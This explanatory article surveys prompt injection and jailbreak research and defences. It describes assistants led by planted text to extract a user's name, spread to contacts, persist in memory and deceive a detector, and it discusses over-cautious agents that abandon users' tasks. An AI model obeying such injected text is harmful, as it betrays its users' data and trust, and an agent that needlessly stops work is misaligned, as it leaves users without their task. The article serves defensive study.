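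With a parameterised query, the developer sends the database a command with a placeholder for the name and supplies the name separately. If an attacker types a command in place of the name, the database looks for a user with that name instead of running the command.

Both attacks work because a developer joins trusted and untrusted text, and the untrusted part takes effect as an instruction. Hackaday's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) pointed out that many security exploits work this way. Willison therefore hoped for a similar fix, in which developers would send a model their instructions and the outside text separately.

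A reader told him that one version of GPT-3 already accepted instructions and input separately, and that attacks in the input still worked. Goodside suggested putting the user's text in quotation marks within a fixed format, but someone found a way around that too. Others proposed using a second model to detect attacks. In one demonstration, the injected text also included an instruction for the detector to report that no injection had taken place, and the detector followed it.

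These repairs failed because a database can look up a name without understanding it, while a model has to interpret a text to translate or summarise it. The text may also contain legitimate instructions. If an email says "please send the figures by Friday", an assistant should include the request in its summary, and perhaps act on it if the user agrees. English has no formal grammar that separates commands from values, as SQL does. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison quotes a security engineer who objected that "Prompt injection isn't an error!", because there is no faulty syntax to correct.

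Willison doubted that a defence that worked in 99% of cases would be enough, because someone would eventually get past it and anyone who can write a sentence can try. Developers would also have to retest their defences with every new version of the model. In April 2023 Willison added a note that separating instructions from data looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with existing designs. In 2025 the NCSC's David C called the comparison with SQL injection dangerous.

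The analogy helped identify the cause, which was the joining of text from different sources, a step developers control. But it also encouraged the hope, associated with the bug framing, that the problem could be fixed completely. Willison came to favour the design framing, and in a later post he advised developers to "limit the blast radius", meaning the damage an attack can do once it succeeds.

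### Instructions hidden in web pages and emails

By early 2023 companies were connecting language models to search engines, email and code editors, so text written by strangers could reach a model without the user typing or even seeing it. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) called attacks that use such text "indirect prompt injection" and tested them on three kinds of system.

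Greshake and colleagues built their own chat assistants on GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model. Depending on the test, these assistants could search, open web pages, read and send email, look up contacts or store notes. The tools used only prepared content, so no attack could reach a real person. The researchers also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which ran on GPT-4 and could read the page open in the user's browser. For this test, they opened pages stored on their own computers, with instructions in a part of the page's code that browsers don't display. The third system they tested was GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers.

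| What the injected text caused | System |
|---|---|
| The assistant tried to get the user's real name and pass it to the attacker through a link | Bing Chat and a purpose-built assistant |
| The assistant told the user they had won a gift card and needed to verify their account | Bing Chat |
| The assistant emailed the injected text to the user's contacts, as a computer worm would | Purpose-built assistant |
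| The assistant fetched new orders from the attacker's server before answering | Purpose-built assistant |
| The assistant saved the attack in its notes, and it took effect again in a later session | Purpose-built assistant |
| The assistant gave false summaries, hid a newspaper's articles or denied that Einstein won a Nobel Prize | Bing Chat |
| The assistant stopped giving useful answers | Bing Chat |
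| The program suggested code of the attacker's choosing | GitHub Copilot |

The attacks took little skill. Greshake and colleagues report that their text often worked on the first attempt, and they left in their spelling mistakes to show how little skill was needed. The attacker didn't have to plan the details either. In one session, the injected text told Bing Chat to persuade the user without raising suspicion, but didn't specify how. A researcher playing the user asked about the weather. Bing Chat asked about plans for the next day, learned that the user was a journalist, and asked whether they wrote under their real name. Once it had the name, it offered a link to an "exclusive" website on a subject the journalist covered.

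Microsoft's Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a known jailbreak, but it followed similar text in a web page. Greshake and colleagues doubted that filtering web pages as well would be enough. They had succeeded with an encoded attack that a simple filter might miss, and a filter capable enough to interpret any instruction might itself follow it.

"Not What You've Signed Up For" (2023) showed what injected text could do, but did not measure how often it would succeed, because a conversation can develop in too many ways. The researchers planted nothing on public websites and had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot or to ChatGPT's plug-ins. Their attack on GitHub Copilot worked much less well inside larger programs. Still, the public was already using Bing Chat when they tested it, and the leak from Microsoft 365 Copilot two years later followed a pattern they had predicted, in which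 an email contains the instructions and private data leaves through a link.

Greshake and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI and Microsoft, but were unsure whether they had found a new vulnerability in the usual sense. People already knew that prompts could steer a model, but the way an attacker could deliver those prompts was new. They compared fixing individual jailbreaks to "Whack-A-Mole".

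### Jailbreaks and injections

A jailbreak can look much like a prompt injection, since both may tell a model to disregard its rules. They differ in who attacks whom:

| Attack | Attacker | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The user | The developer's application |
| Indirect prompt injection | Whoever wrote the email, page or file | The user, through their assistant |
| Jailbreak | The user | The limits that the model's maker trained into it |

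According to Willison (2024), people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. The blog post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his definition, under which an attack counts as prompt injection only if an application combines trusted and untrusted text. Jailbreaking, such as talking a chatbot into giving forbidden advice, doesn't require such an application.

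Not everyone accepts this division. In *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, Schulhoff (2024) says he treated jailbreaks as a kind of prompt injection until an online discussion changed his mind. According to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, OWASP's 2025 list of risks and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, still classify jailbreaks as a kind of prompt injection. A single attack can also fit both categories. Greshake and colleagues put a jailbreak in a web page to make Bing Chat give false summaries, so an outsider was using the technique against the user.

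The distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injection matters because solving one problem would leave much of the other unsolved. A model that refused every harmful request might still forward a private document if an email told it to, because forwarding documents is an ordinary task. Likewise, a model could ignore every instruction in an email and still tell its user how to make a weapon.

### Jailbreaks as failures of training

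Security writers traced prompt injection to a failure to separate trusted text from untrusted text. Machine learning researchers looked for the cause of jailbreaks in how companies train their models. Companies first train a model to predict the text in an enormous collection, then train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why refusals fail.

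One reason jailbreaks work is competing objectives. Training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and staying safe. An attacker can write a request so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or producing an unlikely continuation. The other reason is mismatched generalisation. General training covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model may understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it.

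Wei and colleagues tested these explanations by designing attacks around them. Against leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, the attacks obtained relevant answers to over 96% of the harmful requests tested, including all 32 that the researchers had taken or adapted from the two companies' safety tests. When they reversed the instructions in one attack, it produced no forbidden answers, which suggests the attack worked for the reason they gave. They did not check whether the answers were accurate. They also could not inspect the models' training, so their evidence for the two explanations is indirect.

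These results are compatible with progress in safety training. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 answered requests for forbidden content 82% less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. That figure describes ordinary requests, whereas Wei and colleagues looked for the worst case.

Wei and colleagues also argued that larger models would not solve the problem. More data and computing power do not remove the conflict between objectives, and a more capable model can understand a wider range of unusual text. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow requests in one common text encoding, but GPT-4 could, and it followed them with fewer safeguards. A less capable model used as a filter would miss such requests, so the researchers concluded that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

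Later researchers have mostly built on this account without settling whether it is correct. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two causes a hypothesis and describes the reasons for the failures as "insufficiently understood". *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new support for mismatched generalisation as a cause, based on attacks that combine several techniques.

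Wei and colleagues distinguished jailbreaks from adversarial examples. An altered photograph makes a classifier give a wrong answer, while a jailbreak gets a model to use an ability it has. People can also usually read a jailbreak and see its purpose. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), published the same month, connected the two subjects by describing a program that used gradients, as attacks on image classifiers had, to search automatically for text that would defeat a model's refusals when added to a harmful request.

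Such searches had often failed on language models, because an attacker can brighten a pixel by a tiny amount but has to swap one token for another. Zou and colleagues got 99 of 100 harmful behaviours from Vicuna, a small model whose internal workings were public. They then tried text designed on public models against commercial ones. The text succeeded in up to 84% of cases against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% against Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% against Claude.

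The attacks therefore carried over between models, as Szegedy and colleagues had found with pictures, but they worked better on some models than others. Vicuna's makers had trained it on ChatGPT's output, which may have given it weaknesses similar to those of OpenAI's models. Claude's low figure could mean that it was better protected or just that it was less like Vicuna, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

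Zou and colleagues, who included Nicholas Carlini, warned that language models might follow the same course as image classifiers. Ten years of research on image classifiers had produced defences that almost nobody used in practice, because of their narrow scope and the other drawbacks described earlier. If the same happened with language models, repairing a model after it had learned harmful abilities might never work well. They urged researchers to consider alternatives to this approach.

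### Whether training can remove a behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried to prove that safety training of the usual kind must leave a model open to attack. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

P gives the probability of any text under the whole model. P₋ and P₊ are the bad and good sources, and α (alpha) is the bad source's share before anyone enters a prompt. Safety training makes α small. A prompt changes the shares, because text that the bad source would be more likely to write is evidence that the bad source is writing. By the ordinary rule for updating probabilities, the odds after a prompt s are:

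odds of the bad source = α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

Suppose α is one in a million, and each sentence of the prompt is about 7.4 times as likely under the bad source as under the good one. Seven sentences multiply the odds of the bad source by about 1.2 million, which makes it slightly more likely than the good one. After nine sentences, the odds are about 66 to 1 in favor of the bad source, so the model nearly always continues as the bad source would.

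Wolf and colleagues score each sentence from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good. They proved that some prompt will bring the model's average score to within ε of a level that the bad source never exceeds, or below it, and that this prompt needs no more than about this many sentences:

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

Here β (beta) measures how strongly a typical sentence from the bad source distinguishes it from the good one, and the logarithms are natural. In the example, β is 2 and ε is 0.1, so the formula gives nine sentences. If better training makes the behaviour a thousand times rarer, reducing α from one in a million to one in a billion, the attacker needs only four more sentences, for a total of 13.

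Other precautions also make the attack longer but don't prevent it. If the developer puts a message encouraging good behaviour before the user's text, the length of an attack guaranteed to succeed grows in proportion to the length of that message. If the software generates n answers and picks the best behaved, the attack grows by log(n)/β, or just over two sentences for 100 answers when β is 2. In a conversation, the attacker also has to write more to overcome the model's refusals.

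To test the theory, Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Meta's Llama 2 to write disagreeable text, then used its output to prompt the safety-trained original. They estimated that about three sentences should be enough to make the original write disagreeable text too. As the prompts grew longer, the original began to write like the copy, although in some replies it still tried to avoid doing so. An encouraging message at the start delayed the change by about one sentence.

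The proof depends heavily on dividing the model into two sources. Anyone can split a model's probabilities into two parts, but the theorem also requires the bad part to stay bad whatever the prompt and the two parts to remain distinguishable however long the text becomes. A model that learned to become more cautious as a prompt grew more suspicious might not fit this description. The copy of Llama 2 was also only a stand-in for a bad source inside the original model, and disagreeable behavior is much easier to elicit than working instructions for making a weapon.

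Even if the assumptions hold, the theorem covers only training that makes a behaviour rarer without eliminating it, in a model that nobody modifies during use. It doesn't cover a separate program that checks the output, and Wolf and colleagues note that limiting the length of prompts could offer some protection. Their strongest result is the logarithm in the formula, which explains how a prompt of only a few sentences could produce a behaviour that almost never appears in ordinary tests.

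### Whether a filter can catch forbidden output

A developer who can't rely on training might check a model's answers before the user sees them. *LLM Censorship*, by Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, gives three reasons not to rely on such a filter.

One argument about filtering answers that contain computer programs relies on Rice's theorem, from 1953, which shows that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it behaves in some specified way. A filter therefore cannot recognise every harmful program. But the theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that it does not strictly apply to real ones. It also concerns only procedures that are right every time, and people find antivirus software useful even though it has never met that standard.

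Their second argument covers text of limited length. Suppose a filter allows a soup recipe and forbids instructions for tax fraud. A user asks the model to swap the two, writing the recipe whenever it would have written the instructions, so the filter receives only the recipe. If an encoded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden, the filter has to block the recipe, because the user may know how to decode it. The same reasoning applies to every other text, so the filter must either block everything or allow everything.

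The proof is valid, but it requires a filter to block any text that might conceivably be a coded message, however unlikely. A user who could swap those two texts would need to have the fraud instructions already. Glukhov and colleagues recognise that real attackers would use a general method such as encryption, and a filter can reject text that looks scrambled, though this also blocks some legitimate uses. They also concede that the proof does not cover filters that check the user's request as well as the answer, or that examine the model's internal workings.

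Their remaining argument, that a user can assemble a forbidden answer from permitted pieces, applies to any filter that checks one answer at a time. Even if the filter allows only two answers, such as "yes" and "no", the user can ask for a forbidden text one binary digit at a time, with "yes" for 1 and "no" for 0. At eight digits per character, a text of 1,000 characters takes 8,000 requests. Forbidden information can therefore leak through almost any such filter, but a limit on requests would make the leak very slow. Assembling a harmful program from larger pieces is faster, but the user has to know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together.

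Glukhov and colleagues recommend older security methods, such as monitoring users and controlling access. The software would classify users and sources as trusted or untrusted, and keep text from untrusted sources away from sensitive tools and data. This helps against indirect prompt injection, because the software can record that an email came from outside even if the model fails to track its source. It helps less against jailbreaks, where the attacker is an authorised user and the answer itself may be the harm. Monitoring might expose someone who sends 8,000 strange requests, but it could easily come too late to stop a jailbreak that works the first time.

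## Training models to resist attack or limiting what they can do, from 2024

From 2024, developers whose products let language models read text from strangers had two main ways to protect those products. The machine learning approach was to train the model to give outside instructions less weight than the user's. The security approach was to assume that someone would eventually fool the model, and to build software around it to limit the damage. Some researchers worked on both.

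### Ranking instructions by source

In 2024 OpenAI researchers proposed an "instruction hierarchy" for language models. The developer's instructions rank highest, the user's come next, and text from tools, such as a web page or an email, ranks lowest. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. A bank's chatbot, for example, should switch to Spanish when a customer asks, but keep to the bank's rules on account details whatever the customer types.

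For compatible instructions, the researchers split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed them at different ranks. They then trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. They used other language models to write the attacks and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on the resulting examples. It became more robust on every evaluation, including some with kinds of attack absent from the training data.

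The ranking is still only a learned behavior, and an attacker can look for text that makes the model ignore it. A model can also learn it too well and refuse whenever two instructions seem to conflict, which would help it resist attacks but make it much less useful.

OpenAI later built a training set called IH-Challenge to address such difficulties. Training GPT-5 Mini on it, with new attacks generated along the way, raised the model's average score on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. In OpenAI's breakdown, the score for conflicts between a developer and a user rose from 83% to 95%, but it stayed at 86% for conflicts between a developer and the system-level instructions that outrank the developer. The model's score on IH-Challenge's own test for needless refusals rose from 79% to 100%, though two measures of how well it holds a conversation fell by five and six points.

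### Twelve defences and a stronger attacker

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) applied the rule about adaptive attacks to language models. They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. These defences added protective wording to the prompt, trained the model further, filtered the text, or relied on a secret the attacker did not know. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues tailored their attacks to each defence, and the attacks succeeded in over 90% of test cases against most of the defences. They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants, who collectively defeated every defence they faced.

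Carlini and Florian Tramèr, another of the researchers, had helped to overturn the image defences described earlier. The designers of the language model defences had made much the same mistake as the designers of the image defences, by testing against a fixed list of known attacks. But the 90% figure is a worst case, for skilled attackers with plenty of computing power and many attempts. It is a poor guide to how well a defence would work against someone who copies an attack from a website.

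Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, measured how much a defence's apparent strength depends on the attacker. They defended Qwen3.6-27B, a language model that anyone can download, with Meta-SecAlign, the strongest earlier training method they compared. This reduced the success rate of a combination of six fixed attacks from 99.4% of test cases to 28.9%, and a basic adaptive attack succeeded against the defended model in only 5.5%. But PISmith, which trains a separate language model to attack one particular target, succeeded in 94.0% of cases when allowed ten attempts at each, compared with 97.9% when the model had no defence.

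Peng and colleagues blamed the way earlier methods gave feedback. These methods scored each answer as a whole, which is a blunt signal when a model completes the user's task and also obeys the injected instruction. SecOPD scores each token of the answer instead. The model in training answers a prompt that contains an attack. A frozen copy of the original model receives the same prompt with the attack removed, and software calculates how likely that copy would have been to write each token:

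score of a token = log(probability under the copy that saw no attack) − log(probability under the model in training)

Suppose the model in training gives a probability of 0.5 to a token that starts to obey the injection, while the copy gives it 0.001. The score is about −6.2, and training makes the token much less likely. For a token that serves the user's task, the model might give 0.5 and the copy 0.6. The score is then about +0.2, and training makes the token slightly more likely. The copy is a safe teacher because its input doesn't include the attack. A finished product couldn't use this method because its software can't identify which part of an email is the attack.

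This training reduced PISmith's success rate to 9.0%, whereas scoring whole answers with a similar amount of data had reduced it only to 61.2%. SecOPD also resisted attacks in AgentDojo, a public set of agent tasks that the model had not trained on. Attacks there succeeded in 4.7% of cases, only slightly fewer than the 5.5% for Meta-SecAlign. AgentDojo's attack was fixed, so this comparison probably missed most of the difference between the two defences. The 9.0% is a large improvement against the best attack Peng and colleagues had, but a better attack designed to defeat SecOPD may succeed more often.

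### When more attacks gave a weaker defence

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, found in November 2026 that a tool that finds more successful attacks may not produce a stronger model when a developer trains the model on those attacks. They used two automated tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, to attack the same small model, then retrained a copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that PISmith broke into 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke into 33.39% and collected 4,282.

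He and colleagues then tested both retrained models with three attacks that neither had been trained on. Under the strongest of these, the model trained on PISmith's larger collection followed the attacker in 47.5% of test tasks, and the one trained on RL-Hammer's in 27.5%. Training on more attacks therefore left the agent easier to hijack than training on fewer, though this comparison doesn't show whether training made it worse than no training at all.

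The likely reason is that once an attack tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it earns its reward by repeating it. Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in wording. RL-Hammer's designers had already noticed that its attacks could be scored as varied when it only changed capital letters or added irrelevant text. A model retrained on thousands of rewordings of one trick may learn to resist that trick but remain vulnerable to others.

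The evidence is thin in places. The two percentages represent 19 and 11 tasks out of 40, so the gap of eight could partly be luck. He and his colleagues had also chosen those 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them. But the model trained on the larger collection did worse in three of the four setups they tried, which is at least a good reason to distrust a vendor who advertises the number of attacks used in training.

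The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, gives the attacking model an extra reward when a successful attack uses a strategy that its earlier ones don't explain. The defending model then learns to check whether each action serves the user's request. This check matters because an agent can refuse a harmful request from its user, but refusing isn't enough to handle an injection. The agent has to ignore the injected part of an email and use the rest. Agents trained by cruder methods learn to stop work whenever something looks suspicious, which blocks the attack but leaves the user's task unfinished.

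Prewritten attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against two small models trained this way. Attackers that kept rewriting their text for about 250 attempts exploited at most 10% of the 40 weak spots across the three models tested. One of the small models completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86% before the training.

He and his colleagues also clarified the term "adaptive", which the two fields use differently. Machine learning researchers call an attacker adaptive if they know the defence, while security researchers mean one who keeps adjusting an attack after seeing how the target responds. A defence can face either kind of attacker without facing the other, so a claim that it "survived adaptive attacks" is ambiguous unless it specifies which kind.

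### What the published rates mean

AI companies now report injection rates in system cards, the test reports they publish with new models. The rates below come from several tests and show how much a result depends on the test, so they are not a sound basis for ranking companies.

| Test | Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own indirect attacks, share of attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% |
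| The same | GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% (second-hand figure) |
| The same | GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% |
| Attacks from the security firm Gray Swan, at least one success in 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
| The same | GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Agent that operates a computer screen, without safeguards, one attempt | Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% |
| The same, at least one success in 200 attempts | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% |
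| Browser agent, without safeguards, share of attempts | Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% |
| The same, with safeguards | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% |

OpenAI's best figures come from its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September. Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks and 99.99% of direct ones. OpenAI and Anthropic both released newer models in November 2026, so these rates are already slightly out of date. Anthropic's strongest claim for its own models, made in June, is that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on a Gray Swan benchmark.

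The figure for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model than Astra, is less certain. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. The article takes the indirect figure from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's system card. It also gives 95.80% for GPT-6 Luna, the smallest model in the family. That would make Luna worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Luna, which resisted 97.06% of attacks based on the 2.94% success rate in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI, however, describes both GPT-6 models as substantially more robust than their predecessors. The tests may have changed between versions, or the blog's analysis may contain an error, so 97.13% is better treated as a rough figure.

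Taken at face value, it means that if an attacker makes 1,000 independent attempts and the model resists each with a probability of 97.13%, about 29 succeed:

1,000 × (1 − 0.9713) = 28.7

The attacker has an even chance of at least one success after about 24 attempts. At Astra's rate, about two attempts in 1,000 succeed, so the attacker needs about 330 for an even chance. This is a big improvement for the defender, although 330 emails cost almost nothing to send.

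Real attack attempts are not independent, as the results for Claude Opus 4.6 show. If each attempt on the screen-operating agent had an independent 17.8% chance of working, at least one would succeed in over 90% of scenarios within 12 attempts. VentureBeat reports that attacks had succeeded in only 78.6% of scenarios after 200 attempts. Evidently, some scenarios are easy to attack and others resist almost every attempt. An average success rate therefore hides a few weak spots, and an attacker who finds one can exploit it again. Anthropic's safeguards reduced the share of scenarios breached within 200 attempts only to 57.1%.

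The same model did far better in a restricted coding environment, where all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards. Willison (2026) described an experiment in which people emailed an AI agent running on Opus 4.6 to try to make it reveal a secret, and all 6,000 attempts failed. The agent had been told never to reveal credentials or run commands on the basis of an email, which helped, and the participants may not have been very skilled. Even so, Willison took the result as a sign that the companies' training was making these attacks much harder. The rate at which prompt injection succeeds against Opus 4.6 can be correctly reported as 0%, 17.8% or 78.6%, depending on how it is measured.

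Safeguards can matter more than the model. According to VentureBeat, attacks on a browser agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts when the model's training was the only defense, and in 0.5% with Anthropic's safeguards on. A company that builds its own agent on the same model may not get the lower rate.

Benchmark attacks may not resemble real ones, partly because of how testers choose them. OpenAI tests jailbreaks with prompts that other models wrote to defeat GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of those about high-risk biology, while Astra refused 97.3%. Both numbers are far from what ordinary users would see, and OpenAI warns that older models should be expected to score low on prompts designed to beat them. Tests also go out of date, and OpenAI has dropped two older injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them.

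A model may also resist its own developer's attacks better than other people's. OpenAI uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker, both to train its models and to run its internal injection tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the success rate in OpenAI's internal tests fell about 18-fold. On Gray Swan's attacks it fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, which is roughly a 3.5-fold drop per attempt if attempts are independent. Gray Swan's attacks may simply be harder to resist, but the difference would also be expected if part of the improvement were specific to GPT-Red.

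The same model can perform quite differently in unusual settings. In another of OpenAI's tests, an agent with a browsing task comes across a simulated message board where posts urge it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. OpenAI repeatedly revised this test to make models misbehave. In runs where the agent found the board, GPT-5.6 Sol took the unauthorised action 52% of the time, GPT-6 Sol 11% and Astra never. The 11% is about four times the rate Cross gives for GPT-6 Sol on ordinary indirect attacks.

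Some of these differences may instead make the published rates too pessimistic. Most emails and web pages contain no attack, and many real attackers are less persistent than an automated one. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages measure successful attempts in test environments, not the probability of a breach in a live product. To estimate that probability, a company would have to know how often and how well people attack its product, and what a hijacked agent could reach, which is the only one of these factors it can control.

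### Keeping outside text away from the plan

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues tried to protect an agent without making its language model harder to fool. Their system, CaMeL, develops an earlier suggestion by Willison. One model controls the tools and never reads outside text, which is handled by a second model that has no tools.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to email the minutes of Monday's meeting to whoever chaired it. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

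1. A privileged model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that finds the minutes, extracts the chair's email address from them and sends them to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time.
3. When a line requires someone to understand the minutes, the interpreter passes them to a quarantined model. This model can only return the kind of value the program asks for, in this case an email address.
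4. The interpreter attaches a label to every value, recording where it came from and who is allowed to read it.
5. Before any tool acts, the interpreter compares the labels with a policy that the developer has written. The policy might allow the assistant to send a document only to people who already have access to it, and require the user's approval for anyone else.

If an outsider slips a sentence into the minutes telling the assistant to forward the payroll file, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't open or send files. The privileged model has already written every step of the program, so the sentence can't add one. Computer scientists call this separating control flow (the sequence of actions) from data flow (the values the actions use).

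Separating the two is not enough by itself. The outsider could instead trick the quarantined model into returning the outsider's address as the chair's. The program would then carry out the steps the user wanted but send the minutes to the wrong person. Willison's original suggestion had this weakness, which CaMeL's labels are meant to address. The outsider has no access to the minutes, so the policy stops the email until the user approves it.

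CaMeL solved 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo in the first version of the paper and 77% in a revised one, while an undefended system solved 84%. CaMeL also processes nearly three times as much text, which makes it slower and more expensive.

The system's design makes some of the lost tasks hard to recover. If a user says "do whatever Anna asks in her email", the privileged model can't write the program without knowing what Anna asked, and letting it read her email would expose it to any attack the email contains. Someone also has to write the policies. If these are too strict, the assistant asks for approval so often that users stop reading the requests.

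Debenedetti and colleagues call the security provable, which is a reasonable claim for the actions that the policies cover, as long as the interpreter works correctly. The guarantee doesn't extend to the content of answers. In 2023, a web page persuaded Bing Chat that Einstein never won a Nobel Prize. If a page did the same to the quarantined model, the user would still get a false summary, and no policy would apply because no tool was misused.

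CaMeL fails some tasks and adds to computing bills from the first day, whereas a better-trained model that resists 99.79% of test attacks causes users very little trouble until someone finds an attack it doesn't resist. A developer can use both, and a model that is harder to fool would also reduce the false summaries that CaMeL lets through.

### Simpler limits

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) collects six ways to limit what an agent can do. All six follow the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger any action with serious consequences.

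| Pattern | How it limits the agent |
|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads their results. |
| Plan then execute | The model settles its sequence of actions before reading any outside text. |
| Map-reduce | A separate, isolated model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as a yes or no. |
| Dual model | One model uses tools; another reads outside text and has none. |
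| Code then execute | The model writes a program that fixes the steps in advance, as in CaMeL. |
| Context minimisation | The software removes text that the model no longer needs, such as the user's original prompt, before the next step. |

The NCSC's David C gives an example that suits the map-reduce pattern. A recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden text in their CV telling the model to approve them for interview. If a separate model reads each CV and can return only a score, that candidate may raise their own score but can't lower anyone else's or make the system email them the other applications. The recruiter may still interview an undeserving candidate, so the pattern limits the harm from the attack but doesn't prevent it.

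Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that each pattern makes an agent less flexible. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they advise developers to build agents for particular jobs.

In June 2025 Willison offered a rule that doesn't require choosing an architecture. He warned against giving one agent all three parts of what he called the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Copilot had all three in the attack described at the start, and removing any one would have stopped the leak, even if the model still followed the email's instructions.

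Meta published a similar "Agents Rule of Two" in October 2025. Under this rule, an agent should be able to do at most two of these things within one session: process untrustworthy input, reach sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate with the outside. An agent that needs all three shouldn't act without supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it also covers changes such as deleting a company's files, which does harm even if no data leaks.

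Willison welcomed the rule but objected that two properties can be enough for harm. For example, an agent that reads comments from the public and edits a public website satisfies the rule because it has no private data, yet a comment could still make it vandalise the site. The rule also barely covers harm from false answers, which needs only untrusted input and a user who believes what they read. Both rules work best as a quick test for the worst designs. To apply them, a developer needs to know only what the agent can do, which is far easier to establish than how often someone can fool it.

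Restrictions like these can be hard to keep in a product that appeals to people because it can do so many things. An assistant that reads email, searches private files and replies on the user's behalf needs all three parts of the trifecta. For such a product, Meta's rule amounts to asking for the user's approval, which protects users only to the extent that they check what they are approving.

### Confused deputies and gullible staff

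In December 2025 David C set out a security argument for starting from these limits. He refers to an old problem called the confused deputy. In the classic example, a compiler, the program that turns source code into software, had permission to write to a company's billing file. Users didn't, but a user could name the billing file as the place to put the compiler's output, and the compiler would overwrite it. Programmers can fix such a flaw by making the program use the permissions of whoever made the request.

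That fix requires a reliable record of who made the request, which a language model lacks. David C therefore calls language models inherently confusable and advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead of looking for a cure. An attacker who fools a model with access to a tool can, at worst, do whatever they could do with direct access to that tool.

Most of David C's advice is familiar security practice. Besides limiting what the model can do, developers should learn about prompt injection, which many experienced ones haven't heard of or mistake for SQL injection. They can make attacks harder by marking outside text as data, but shouldn't rely on blocking known phrases, because an attacker can always reword them. David C also tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. Finally, developers should record what the model reads and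 does. An attacker usually needs several attempts to succeed, so a run of failed tool calls may be an early warning.

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in March 2026 using a different comparison. It found that the most effective real attacks had come to resemble social engineering, which is manipulating people with lies, false urgency or borrowed authority. A con artist might make the same false claim of authorisation to a new employee as the attacker makes in the opening example.

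This comparison explains why filters do badly. Some companies sell "AI firewalls" that classify incoming text as safe or malicious. To recognise the restructuring email as an attack, a filter would have to know that no such meeting took place and that the compliance system is fake. OpenAI says this is as hard as detecting a lie, and the filter often lacks the context to do it.

Companies already manage the risk that their employees will be deceived. In OpenAI's example, a customer service worker can give refunds and gift cards, and some customers will lie to get them. The company trains the worker and sets rules, but it also uses software to cap refunds and flag suspicious messages. A cap makes losses from an AI agent easier to predict too. Suppose an agent can refund at most $50 per request and attackers succeed in 2.87% of 1,000 attempts. The company loses up to about $1,450. Without a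 cap, the loss depends on how much the attackers ask for.

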